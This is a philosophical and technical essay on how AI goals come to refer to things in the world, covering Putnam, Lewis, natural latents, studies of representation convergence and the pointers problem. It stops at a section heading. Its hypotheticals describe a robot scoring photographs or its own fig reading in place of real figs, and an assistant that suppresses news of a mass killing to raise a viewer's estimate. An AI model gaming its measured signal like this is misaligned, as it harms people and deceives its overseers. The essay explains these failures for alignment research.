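The last two columns agree in every row. If π is the permutation and B is the set of things in the basket, the sentence is true under the permuted reading when π(fig) belongs to π(B), which happens exactly when the fig belongs to B. The same holds for longer sentences and for relations such as "is beside". Three objects allow six such readings, including the ordinary one, and ten objects allow 3,628,800. Knowing when every sentence is true doesn't help anyone choose among them.

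Button reports Vann McGee's qualification that a name should refer to the same thing in every situation where that thing exists, and to nothing elsewhere. The reading in the table meets this condition because all three objects exist in all eight situations. But suppose we add a situation in which the stone has been ground to dust. The permuted reading takes "the fig" to refer to the stone, so the phrase would refer to nothing there, even if the fig were in the basket, and the two readings would no longer agree. Permutation is therefore harder to carry out when things can come into existence and disappear.

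Where it does work, it makes little difference to a goal. If the robot's goal is that the fig be in the basket, the robot succeeds in the same four situations on either reading, even though the parts of the goal refer to completely different things. A utility function assigns numbers to situations, so it also assigns the same numbers on either reading.

Even a reading on which F refers to images of figs could be harmless. If each fig is paired with one image of it, and "is in the basket" applies to an image exactly when the fig it shows is in the basket, a robot with this goal would still have to fetch the figs. The photograph in front of the camera was a problem because it satisfied the whole goal with no figs in the kitchen, and no permutation of this kind has that result.

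But the words have to change reference together. If we take "the fig" on the permuted reading and "is in the basket" on the ordinary one, the sentence means that the stone is in the basket, which is true in different situations from the original. So a researcher who labels a network's states one at a time can't ignore what the parts refer to.

### How every belief could come out true

Putnam's stronger argument builds a reading from scratch. Its target is the claim that even an ideal theory, one that passes every test we could devise, might be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Model-Theoretic Argument and the Completeness Theorem* sets it out for a theory in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not", and assumes that the world is infinite and that the theory correctly says so:

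1. The ideal theory is consistent.
2. By Gödel's completeness theorem, every consistent theory of this kind has a model, meaning a collection of objects and a way of assigning them to its words that makes all its sentences true. The objects may be numbers.
3. By the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, it also has a model with exactly as many objects as the world.
4. Replace each object in that model with a thing in the world. The theory's words now refer to real things, and every sentence is true.

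Putnam makes sure that the new reading agrees with observation. In one version of his argument, words for observable things keep their ordinary reference, so only words such as "electron" can change what they refer to. In another, the observations are sensations, so "cat" and "dog" can change what they refer to as well. The second version fits the robot better, since its observations are pixels.

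Suppose the camera shows a shut cupboard, and the robot believes there are figs inside, but the cupboard contains only a stone. We can let F refer to the stone, and let the robot's words for "soft" and "sweet" apply to whatever makes its other beliefs true. We can always do this if the robot's beliefs are consistent and the world is big enough. The robot then has no false beliefs about figs.

This does threaten satisfaction conditions. If any reading that fits the observations and makes the robot's beliefs true is acceptable, then the robot can satisfy the goal of having figs in the kitchen by consistently believing that they are there. A robot that overwrote its estimate and changed its other memories to match would have succeeded, so scoring the world would be no different from scoring a belief.

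Lewis (1984) points out in *Putnam's Paradox* that Putnam's argument needs only the fact that almost any world can satisfy almost any theory. The exceptions are worlds with too few things in them and theories that contradict themselves. This is close to Newman's observation, and Lewis credits Newman with anticipating the argument. The theory doesn't have to be ideal, so the argument also applies to a robot with ordinary beliefs.

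Putnam's objection assumes that nothing determines what words refer to except the aim of making the whole theory true. Lewis calls this global descriptivism. A local version is harmless. A detective can introduce the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders, and can be wrong that such a person exists, because "murder" and the other words in the description already have referents. If the entire vocabulary gets its reference this way at once, no words have an independently settled meaning that could make the theory false. Lewis compares this to a joke about a philosopher who dismisses a counterexample as a misreading because he intended his theory to have no counterexamples.

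As Button stresses, Putnam thought it absurd that our words refer to nothing in particular, and he used that absurdity to refute a certain kind of realism. In its place, he proposed to explain our understanding of a language by our procedures for verifying its sentences. This would be uncomfortable for the robot's owner, because a fake that passed every check would again seem to meet the goal, although Putnam allows the procedures to improve over time.

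### Natural and unnatural referents

Lewis keeps the realism and rejects global descriptivism. He favours G. H. Merrill's reply, which places the missing constraint in the referents themselves. Most classes of things are miscellaneous, but a few have boundaries that follow real similarities and differences in nature, and these few are better candidates for reference. Other things being equal, a reading that makes F refer to figs is therefore better than one that makes it refer to a jumble of stones and cups chosen to make the robot's beliefs true.

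Naturalness comes in degrees. Lewis thinks that the properties of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, are the most natural. On his view, other classes are less natural the longer the chain of definitions needed to link them to physics. The chain for cats or pencils is long, but the chain for a miscellaneous class would be far longer. The correct reading of people's words is the one with the best overall balance of natural referents and true beliefs, which is why people had words for cats before they had words for quarks.

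Lewis gives no formula for this balance, but an invented one shows how it might work. Suppose the robot has 100 beliefs that involve F. If F means "fig", 95 of them are true; if it means "fig or plastic fig", 97 are true; and if it means a miscellaneous class assembled to make the beliefs true, all 100 are. Compared with "fig", the second reading needs one extra step of definition and the third needs 50. If we subtract one point for each extra step, the three readings score 95, 96 and 50, so "fig or plastic fig" scores highest. If we subtract three points, they score 95, 94 and −50, and "fig" scores highest. The miscellaneous class scores lowest both times, which is the result Lewis needs against Putnam. The choice between the other two depends on how heavily extra steps count against true beliefs. Lewis admits that this is vague and accepts the moderate indeterminacy that results.

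Plastic figs are a serious problem for the owner, but it would be worse if the robot's goal referred to its own fig reading, the number in its memory that rises when the camera shows figs. The reading may be easier to define in physical terms than a fig, since it is just a pattern of charges in a chip. Nobody has written out both definitions in full, so it is hard to be sure. But if the reading has the shorter definition, it is a more natural referent than the fruit.

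Button raises two more general doubts: it is unclear how anyone could find out how natural a property is, and nothing guarantees that exactly one reading of our best theory will rank highest. (Natural latents, variables that an observer can recover from many different parts of a system, are an attempt to define something like naturalness mathematically.) *Lewis on magnetism* argues that this view was never Lewis's considered theory, against Frederique Janssen-Lauret and Fraser MacBride, who say they have decisive evidence that it was.

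### "Just more theory"

Putnam's general reply to proposals of this kind was that the constraint they add is "just more theory." Suppose somebody says that a word refers to whatever stands in the right causal relation to it. Putnam answers that this adds a few sentences to our total theory, and the new sentences are as easy to reinterpret as the old ones. "Causes" will refer to causation on one interpretation and to some other relation on another, and the causal theory of reference will come out true on both. "Natural" can be reinterpreted in the same way.

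Lewis answers that a constraint is different from a description of it. The causal theorist requires words to actually stand in the causal relation to their referents, rather than requiring a reading to make the sentences of the causal theory true. Similarly, the referents have to *be* natural, and it isn't enough for the word "natural" to apply to them on some reading.

Suppose an engineer types the sentence "F refers to the things that cause F to fire" into the robot's memory. Putnam would be right that this doesn't settle what F refers to, because the sentence also has to be interpreted. If the engineer instead connects a camera, so that figs on the counter cause F to fire, this creates a causal connection without adding a sentence to the robot's beliefs. If causal connections help to determine reference, this one does so even if the robot has no concept of causation.

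Lewis concedes that a determined sceptic can keep the dispute going by asking what makes the words in each of the realist's replies refer, since the realist can answer only with more words. But the realist's account may still be true, and its words may refer for exactly the reason it gives. Lewis concludes that reference isn't entirely up to us, though he sees why Putnam's retort is tempting. Language depends on human convention, so it is natural to suppose that we make a theory of reference true by intending it. If we did, any constraint on reference would be something we say or think, and so more theory.

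His answer seems correct, and it removes the reason for thinking that no constraint could work, but it doesn't establish which constraint is right. Lewis thought causal theories less reliable than their supporters did, and preferred to let causal relations appear in the descriptions that people attach to words. The answer also matters in practice, because an owner who tells the robot "by figs I mean real figs, not pictures" has given it another sentence, which helps only if the robot's concepts of real things and pictures already refer to the right things.

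### Reading a goal from behaviour

On Lewis's account, the correct reading is the one that does best overall. Interpretationism applies a similar idea to everything a system does, holding that its beliefs and goals are whatever the best overall reading of its behaviour assigns to it. Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who starts out knowing nothing of a speaker's language and looks for a reading that makes the speaker mostly right and reasonably consistent. For Daniel Dennett, a system has a goal if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that goal. According to Stalnaker's *Lewis on Intentionality* (2004), Lewis's own version says that the correct interpretation is the admissible one that comes closest to making a person's total theory true. Stalnaker finds this hard to reconcile with Lewis's rejection of a linguistic account of how thoughts get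 their content.

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend a related approach to language models. In their earlier book, they looked at how a network was trained. Here they start with ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France and answers it. They argue that mental states are connected, so a system that answers questions must also have beliefs, goals and many other mental states. They conclude that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. Like interpretationists, they start from what the system does as a whole, but they treat "it understood the question" as something people can observe. They also deny that their argument depends on functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by their roles.

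Much of Cappelen and Dever's case consists of replies to sceptics. To those who say that a language model is "just" autocomplete, they answer that Michael Jordan is a basketball player without being just a basketball player. To those who point to the models' strange mistakes, they answer that children also give irrelevant answers and make things up, and nobody concludes that children have no minds. These are good replies, but they concern whether a system has goals at all. Watching the robot come home with a bag of fruit might convince us that it has a goal without settling what the goal is about.

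Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that even the first question has an objective answer. They examine a measure from MacDermott and colleagues, which rates behaviour as more directed at a goal the better we can predict it by assuming the system is optimising for that goal. A mouse that keeps turning towards the cheese in a maze scores high for cheese, and one that wanders at random scores low. But if the maze contains no cheese, searching for it looks the same as wandering. And if the mouse is drawn into a black hole whichever way it turns, every path is optimal for a mouse that wants to reach the black hole.

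Some of these cases have technical solutions. Everitt and colleagues, for instance, propose measuring what an agent is able to do first and then how fully it uses those abilities. Rajcic and Søgaard think the problem of granularity is deeper. It is unclear whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, and whether it wants to eat the cheese or only to have it. A goal that consists of several conditions is generally hard to tell apart from one with an additional condition. Methods that look inside a network have the same problem, because a researcher still has to decide which goals to look for. The calculations also become intractable when several agents reason about one another. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such a measure shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

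That may be less of a concession than it sounds. How well a model fits is a fact about the system, and two models that fit equally well today may not fit equally well tomorrow.

Suppose the robot has run 300 errands, and figs in the kitchen and a high fig reading have always occurred together. One interpreter says the robot's goal is to get figs, and another says its goal is to get a high fig reading. If both hypotheses give each of the robot's choices a probability of 0.9, their likelihood ratio after 300 errands is (0.9/0.9)³⁰⁰ = 1, so the choices are not evidence for one hypothesis over the other.

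Davidson's preference for interpretations that make the system right may even favour a wrong interpretation. Suppose the robot brings home wax figs, sees a high reading and goes off to charge. An interpreter who tries to attribute as few mistakes as possible will say that the robot wanted the high reading rather than figs, just as the strongest correlation favoured images over fruit.

Squeezing the figs and returning the wax ones to the store would instead be evidence that the robot wants figs. A more direct test is to leave a photograph and some tape within its reach. If a robot that wants figs would still go to the store with probability 0.95, and one that wants the reading would go with probability 0.1, then a single trip to the store favours the first hypothesis by 9.5 to 1. The test works only if the robot knows that the tape is reliable, since even the robot that scored images went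 to the store when the tape was unreliable.

An interpretationist can count what the robot would do in such cases as part of its behaviour, whether or not anyone runs the test. If the two readings fitted equally well in every possible situation, there might be no fact about which goal the robot had, but the owner would have no reason to worry, because the robot would fetch figs whenever a robot with the right goal would. If the interpretationist counts only the 300 errands, the goal is indeterminate, and the robot might fail to fetch figs in other situations.

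## Whether different minds form the same concepts

If the world contains natural classes of the kind Lewis described, finding them would help any system predict the world, so a person and a robot could arrive at the same concept of figs without anyone arranging it. John Wentworth proposed this idea, which is called the natural abstraction hypothesis. An abstraction is a short summary that keeps what is useful for prediction and leaves out the rest, as "fig" leaves out the position of every seed. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a post that argues against the hypothesis, describes it as the claim that we should expect "a wide variety of cognitive systems" to converge on some abstractions.

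The hypothesis interests designers because it would give them something to aim at. As *Convergence of abstractions* explains, if the environment largely determines which abstractions a system learns, then a good enough world model may already contain an accurate representation of what people value, and designers could try to attach a goal to it. (The same text calls this "far from a sufficient plan" for building a safe superintelligence.)

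Word learning offers some evidence that different minds form the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples. Three examples of "fig" can't rule out "fig or plastic fig", let alone stranger categories, so a child who learns the word that fast must have narrowed down the candidates before hearing it. But the philosopher W. V. O. Quine observed that two models can make exactly the same predictions and have completely different internal structures. Wentworth and Lorell ask when a concept in one such model is sure to have a counterpart in the other.

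### Two thousand tosses of a coin

Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 tosses, X₁ and X₂, and gets 712 heads in the first and 694 in the second. The bias, which is the coin's long-run proportion of heads, is a latent variable, Λ, and it has two useful relations to the batches.

One is mediation. If every bias was equally likely at the start, you would expect 500 heads in the second batch before seeing any tosses, and about 712 after seeing the first batch. But if somebody tells you that the bias is exactly 0.7, you should expect 700, and the first batch no longer makes any difference. The bias accounts for everything that one batch can tell you about the other:

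P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

The other is redundancy, which means that either batch is enough to work out the latent variable. With a bias of 0.7, about 95 per cent of batches of this size give an estimate between 0.67 and 0.73, so it hardly matters which batch you look at. In the ideal case, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Real cases fall short of this, and Wentworth and Lorell measure the shortfall by entropy, the average uncertainty that remains:

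H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε,

where ε is small. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin.

A natural latent is a latent variable that meets both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a container. You can work out the temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once you know it, the details of one chunk barely help you predict the details of a distant one. The colour of a bicycle in a photograph meets the redundancy condition, since you can see it in any small patch of the bicycle's frame. But it probably doesn't mediate between the patches, because they also share the lighting.

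The two conditions conflict. You can't determine the bias to six decimal places from a thousand tosses, so the exact bias isn't redundant. Rounding it to the nearest tenth helps with redundancy, but the rounded bias no longer mediates perfectly. If you know only that the bias is between 0.65 and 0.75 and the first batch has 740 heads, you should still expect more than 700 in the second. Larger batches reduce the conflict because they allow finer rounding. For a similar reason, Wentworth and Lorell prefer to treat 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500 rather than as 1,000 separate observations.

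### Translating between the owner and the robot

Their first theorem connects the two conditions. If Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and a quantity M can be worked out from either X₁ or X₂ alone, then Λ determines M.

The proof is short in the exact case. Suppose Λ didn't determine M, so that for some value of Λ, M could still be "figs" or "plums" with equal probability. Given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the answers worked out from each would be independent too and would disagree half the time. But both answers are always M, so they can never disagree.

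The theorem holds approximately when its conditions hold approximately. In the coin example, let M be whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. The second batch gives the same answer unless the coin is close to fair, and Wentworth and Lorell calculate that knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about M on average. The theorem's bound is twice this error, so someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about M.

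Their main theorem is about two agents, here the owner and the robot. It assumes that:

1. they agree on how to pick out two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and give the same probabilities to everything that might be observed there;
2. each agent has a latent variable that mediates between X₁ and X₂.

Under these assumptions, the owner can be sure that her latent variable is a function of whichever one the robot uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

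If the owner's latent is natural, the first theorem guarantees a translation, because the robot's latent mediates and hers is redundant. For the converse, the robot could use X₁ itself as its latent. Once X₁ is known, it gives no further information about X₂, so it trivially mediates. The same is true of X₂ with the roles swapped. The owner can therefore be sure of a translation only if her latent can be worked out from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

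Suppose a crate at the market holds either figs or plums, and X₁ and X₂ are two handfuls of fruit from it. Suppose also that nothing about one handful except the kind of fruit helps predict the other. The kind of fruit is then a natural latent. The robot might file crates under twelve codes that combine the fruit with the stall it came from. By the theorem, each code corresponds to only one kind of fruit, so the owner can translate "code 7" as "figs" even if she has never thought about stalls. If the robot's latent variable is also natural, the translation works in both directions.

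### What the theorem leaves open

The translation may be hard to find or to compute. A robot whose latent variable was a complete pixel-by-pixel record of the first handful would satisfy the theorem, because the kind of fruit is a function of those pixels. But it would have no compact concept of figs for a designer to use. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents would still have to work out which words go with which latents, and that this would be hard.

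There are informal reasons to expect capable systems to use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the observations, so it suits a system that can pass on only a limited amount of information. It is also the largest variable that every observation reveals, so it suits a system that has to cope with missing or wrong inputs. These reasons are plausible, but the theorem doesn't depend on them or establish them.

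The theorem also relates latent variables only to each other, not to fruit. If X₁ and X₂ are views of an object from the left and the right, any natural latent over them must be the same for a perfect wax fig and a real one. The owner and the robot could share this latent exactly, and it would still be a concept of things that look like figs. If X₁ and X₂ are instead the object's taste and the texture of its inside, a natural latent could separate fruit from wax. So the distance problem remains, now as a question about which parts of the world the two agents have in common.

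Many pairs of observations have no natural latent, and even where one exists, the theorem doesn't guarantee that people's values depend on it. The owner might want figs like the ones her grandmother grew, and a robot that had every natural latent in the market could lack that concept.

### Do neural networks agree about what is similar?

The theorem makes the hypothesis precise, but only evidence can show whether real learners converge. Much of the recent work responds to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that neural networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Images and text are like two sets of shadows, and a good enough learner might infer the same objects from either.

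The paper's main test compares what two networks treat as similar. It uses 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, the test finds the 10 other pictures that a vision model represents most similarly, and the 10 other captions that a language model represents as most similar to the picture's own caption. The picture's score is the fraction of the 10 pictures whose captions are among those 10 captions, so two matches give a score of 0.2. Unrelated models would average 10/1,023, or about 0.01.

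Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks also represented data more similarly to each other. Better language models had representations more similar to those of vision models, even though many of the vision models were trained only on images. But the highest similarity score between a vision model and a language model was only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

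Huh and colleagues suggest that models converge on similar representations because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, because larger models are better at finding the best representation, and because networks favour simple solutions. They also argue mathematically that certain learners represent two things as similar when the things occur together more often than by chance. If pictures and text both preserved all the information about the world, the same things would occur together in both, and the learners would end up with the same similarities. Huh and colleagues accept that real pictures and text don't preserve everything, since an idea such as a belief in freedom of speech is hard to show in a photograph.

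Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that two statistical effects had inflated some of the evidence. Longer vectors can score as similar even when they are random. Deeper networks have more layers, and researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances of a lucky one. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, and found the score τ that shuffled data rarely exceed. They then replaced each raw score *s* with

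max((*s* − τ) / (1 − τ), 0).

A raw score of 0.5 falls to about 0.17 if τ is 0.4.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between agreement and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one common measure, which compares the whole pattern of similarities at once, but stayed near 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour score. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which things are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. Shi, Han and colleagues (*From Plato to Aristotle*, 2026) reply that the correction for picking the best pair of layers could have removed the overall trend, so wider convergence remains an open question.

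*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) increased the number of candidate neighbours from 1,024 to 15 million, and the agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may just be the only other car, so both models pick it. Among millions, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption that names the same make.

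The agreement still stayed stable at every size when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1 per cent of candidates as neighbours. (Ten out of 1,024 is also about 1 per cent, so the original test had measured this coarser kind of agreement.) Vision and language models therefore seem to share broad categories but arrange the things within each category differently. More detailed captions increased the agreement, but only up to 100–250 words. Sharing broad categories might be enough to tell figs from cups, but the owner also needs the robot to tell real figs from wax ones, which is a much finer distinction.

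Koepke and colleagues also found that the newest language models no longer followed the upward trend on tests of knowledge and reasoning. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) traces part of this to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and agreement with a vision model was 0.46 on the short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 on careful human-written descriptions. Cutting those descriptions to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation only to 0.59, so caption quality mattered more than length. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) likewise reports that correcting for noise in captions changes which models appear to agree most.

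With good captions, agreement between vision and language models rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. But this study again used 10 neighbours among 1,024 pictures, so the objection that the agreement is coarse still applies.

Most of these tests also use static images and text, whereas a robot's world model has to predict the effects of the robot's actions. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) begins to examine such models and describes the extension to them as largely unexplored.

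### Translation without a dictionary

A more demanding test is to translate one model's vectors into another's. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for text embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole passages of text. Two embedding models usually give the same sentence completely different vectors. Jha and colleagues trained their translator on one model's vectors for a million passages and the other model's vectors for a million different passages, so no passage appeared in both forms.

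The translator converts vectors from either model into a common form and then into the other model's form. It is trained so that a second network can't tell its output apart from the other model's real vectors, a vector translated there and back returns to where it started, and passages that were similar before translation remain similar afterwards. This is a large-scale version of matching "fig" with "Feige" by comparing distances.

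To test it, they translated vectors for new passages and checked how often the closest vector in the other model belonged to the same passage. The table gives this proportion for four pairs of models:

| Translation | No translation, questions and Wikipedia answers | Translated, questions and Wikipedia answers | Translated, tweets | Translated, medical records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
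| Granite to GTE | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| GTR to E5 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| GTE to Stella | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each batch of the main test had 8,192 candidates, so a score of 0.99 is remarkable. The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because GTE and Stella were both developed from an older model called BERT, and their vectors matched even before translation. The best evidence comes from pairs such as Granite and GTR, which have different origins and whose raw vectors had no obvious similarity.

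The translators had learned from questions and Wikipedia answers, and most did much worse on medical records. This could be a fault in the translators rather than a sign that the models' concepts differ. Training was also unstable, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts. Still, a designer who used such a translation to find the robot's concept of figs would have least reason to trust it in unfamiliar cases, where it would matter most. The result also covers only models trained on text with similar objectives, and Jha and colleagues limit their version of the hypothesis to models that share a type of data and an objective.

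### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force

Models that resemble each other might still all miss the pattern that explains their data. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler predicted the planets' positions by fitting ellipses to their orbits. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that also acts on falling apples. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a neural network that learned to predict orbits would also learn Newton's concept of force.

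Researchers trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best fitted those predictions. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The network's predictions fitted a different formula in each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't include the distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities produced Newton's law every time.

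Vafa and colleagues found something similar in the board game Othello, even though board games had supplied the best evidence that predicting text can lead to representing the world. They took networks that had learned from lists of moves and trained them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often had some squares wrong but exactly the right legal moves. On new tasks, the networks tended to treat two boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. They had learned the distinctions that their training rewarded and blurred the others, just as a robot would blur the distinction between real and wax figs if nobody ever penalised it for wax ones.

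These results count against the hope that accurate prediction alone will produce the concepts a scientist would use. They don't contradict Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, because a network could keep a long record of past positions without using anything like a concept of force, even if someone else could work out a great deal of physics from that record.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own label, so the network had to learn from training that bin 3,000 was next to bin 3,001, and it never did so properly. When Liu and colleagues tried to read a map of space from the network's internal vectors, a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds.

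Liu and colleagues gave their own networks the coordinates as plain numbers and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. These networks learned to predict orbits by fitting ellipses, as Kepler had. When the researchers also limited the input to a planet's recent positions, the networks developed representations of Newton's force. Over a short enough interval, a planet's next position depends only on its last two, so a network given only recent positions can't fit a whole ellipse and has to compute the force.

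This result gives the natural abstraction hypothesis some support, because a few general assumptions were enough to lead an ordinary network to Newton's concept. But it shows that two learners who study the same planets and predict their motion well can still form different concepts because one has a longer memory. The ellipse and the force are both real patterns, so a designer can't assume that a robot will find the one the owner has in mind.

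### Chairs, friendship and justice

Wentworth and Lorell's examples are mostly physical, such as gases, coins and dice. Figs probably fit their scheme too, since they form one of the natural groups Millikan described. Many things people care about are harder to fit into it.

Stools, rocking chairs and aeroplane seats have little in common except that one person can sit on them. A learner that never had to deal with sitting might have no reason to group them together. A household robot would have a reason, because the category helps it predict where people will sit. That reason depends on the people in the house, not just on the furniture.

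Friendship and justice depend on people even more, since our social instincts and the histories of particular societies probably did a lot to shape the human versions of these concepts. Some of the words also express a judgement. An ant trap deceives ants, yet few people would call the person who set it dishonest. Soldiers who lay an ambush deceive the enemy, but most people think it much worse to wave a white flag and then attack. Knowing who deceived whom isn't enough to make these distinctions, because they depend partly on what people approve of.

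A machine could still learn such concepts by studying people, since human judgements are part of the world too, but it would then be getting them from us. A system that learned mainly from physics experiments, or from playing games against itself, might never form them. Even an order for "some nice figs" combines both kinds of concept, because many learners would probably form the concept "fig", while "nice" depends on the owner's taste.

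### Who is observing, and what they learned from

A related objection is that naturalness depends on the observer. People describe a gas by its pressure, volume and temperature because they can't follow each molecule. A being that could would lose information by using this summary, and a being with different senses might prefer another one. Koepke and colleagues make a similar point using the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that every animal lives in its own perceptual world, which for a tick consists of differences in temperature.

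Some sets of concepts are still better than others. Observers who can measure a gas only in bulk will predict its behavior better if they use temperature than if they use an arbitrary summary. The theorem applies only to agents who agree about the same observations. The owner can smell and taste figs, but a robot with a camera and a gripper can't, so their concepts are most likely to match where the robot can see or feel the same differences the owner perceives.

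The strongest objection to the evidence from neural networks is that nearly all of them learned from things people made. People chose what to photograph, wrote the captions and divided the world into words, so the networks may form similar concepts because their training data reflects the same human choices. Koepke and colleagues say that overlapping internet data would lead us to expect the broad agreement they found. Huh and colleagues note that researchers often try to build systems that think like people, which could make the systems alike even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that representations converge "overwhelming", but finds no consensus on what they converge to.

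Agreement between networks also can't settle what their concepts refer to. If two networks learned from the same photographs and neither ever encountered the inside of a plastic fig, both could have the concept "fig or plastic fig" and agree perfectly. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises this difficulty, called the disjunction problem, as an objection to the Platonic hypothesis. It argues that without a better account of what determines a representation's content, researchers may mistake a spurious correlation for a representation of reality.

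For the fig errand, the source of the agreement may not matter much. The owner wants the robot to have the human concept of figs, and a robot that learned it from photographs and recipes would do. The source becomes important once a system learns more from its own experience than from ours. If the world led the networks to their shared concepts, further learning should preserve them, but if the concepts came from human data, the system might gradually replace them with ones that predict its own observations better. Comparing networks that all learned from the internet can't distinguish these possibilities. A better test would look for familiar categories in a network that learned from data people did little to shape, such as recordings of a forest or a robot's own unguided handling of objects.

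## Human goals stated in terms of the human's own picture of the world

The robot's owner also thinks with a world model, and her goals use its categories. If she asks for figs, this hardly matters, because the robot probably has a similar category. But suppose she has a bad cough and asks for *warming* figs. She believes that every food either warms or cools the body and that warming foods drive out a cough. Her model has a variable for this property, while the robot's model of food might have variables for sugar, fibre and water but none for this property.

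Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that human goals in general are functions of latent variables in a person's own model. It is often unclear what those variables stand for outside the model. *The Open Problems of the AI Alignment Field and their Cruxes* (2026) still lists the problem as part of value learning, the unsolved task of getting an AI to learn what people want.

### The formal statement

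Wentworth models a person as an ideal reasoner, so that none of the trouble comes from human irrationality. The person's world model is a causal diagram, a set of variables X with arrows from causes to effects. The person chooses the action *a* that maximises

E[u(X) | do(A = *a*)].

The "do" means that the person works out what would follow from making A equal *a*, rather than from learning that A equals *a*. Learning that the owner took her umbrella is evidence of rain, but making her take it wouldn't cause rain.

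Most of the variables in X, such as trees, cars and other people's moods, are latent. Even a perfect reasoner couldn't work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it.

As with Hibbard and his dogs, people care about the true values of these variables, not their own estimates. One reader of the post suggests that this is only because we tend to discover the truth eventually, so a friend's hidden misery would upset us later. Wentworth's own review of the post describes a case that counts against this. Someone pays to have their name etched on a plaque and sent out of the solar system on a spacecraft. If a technician removes the plaque at the last minute, the customer will probably never find out, but they still didn't get what they paid for.

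The pointers problem is to identify which functions of which variables, if any, in the environment or another world model correspond to the latent variables in the person's model. A solution would also have to explain what "correspond" means and how to turn the correspondence into an objective for an AI. Wentworth calls the variables pointers because people experience them as things in the world that they can learn about, not as parts of a model.

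Some human concepts surely correspond to something real. An alien with a very different model could still notice that examining one tree is a way to learn about others. But the concepts of a ghost and a perpetual motion machine probably don't refer to anything in the world.

### A mass killing that stays out of the news

Suppose an AI assistant tries to learn what someone wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In some of these worlds, a mass killing is happening in a distant country. The person ranks such a world low if the pictures include a news report about the killing, but otherwise doesn't notice it.

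Let u be 1 if there is no mass killing and 0 if there is, and suppose that a viewer who sees no sign of one is 99 per cent sure that there is none:

| What happens | True utility | The viewer's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant prevents the killing, at a visible cost of 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| The killing takes place and nobody reports it | 0 | 0.99 |
| The killing takes place and the news reports it | 0 | 0 |

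An assistant that maximises the estimate lets the killing happen unreported. If reports have already appeared, suppressing them raises the estimate from 0 to 0.99 without saving anyone.

Wentworth explains this as a failure to distinguish E[u(X)] from u(X), and notes that the explanation works only if u(X) has a true value that the estimate can differ from. Here it clearly does, since people either die or they don't. The case therefore resembles that of the robot and the photograph, with the person's eyes in place of the robot's camera.

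A natural remedy is to ask the person to rank the assistant's possible actions instead of pictures of the results. This would work for someone who could predict everything an action would lead to, had an accurate model of the world, and could represent the action in that model. Real people fall short on all three. A premodern thinker, for example, might have had no way to represent genetic engineering. Accuracy is also hard to define. People usually judge a model by how well it predicts their observations, but a model could predict every news broadcast correctly and still be wrong about what the broadcasts leave out.

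### People one will never meet

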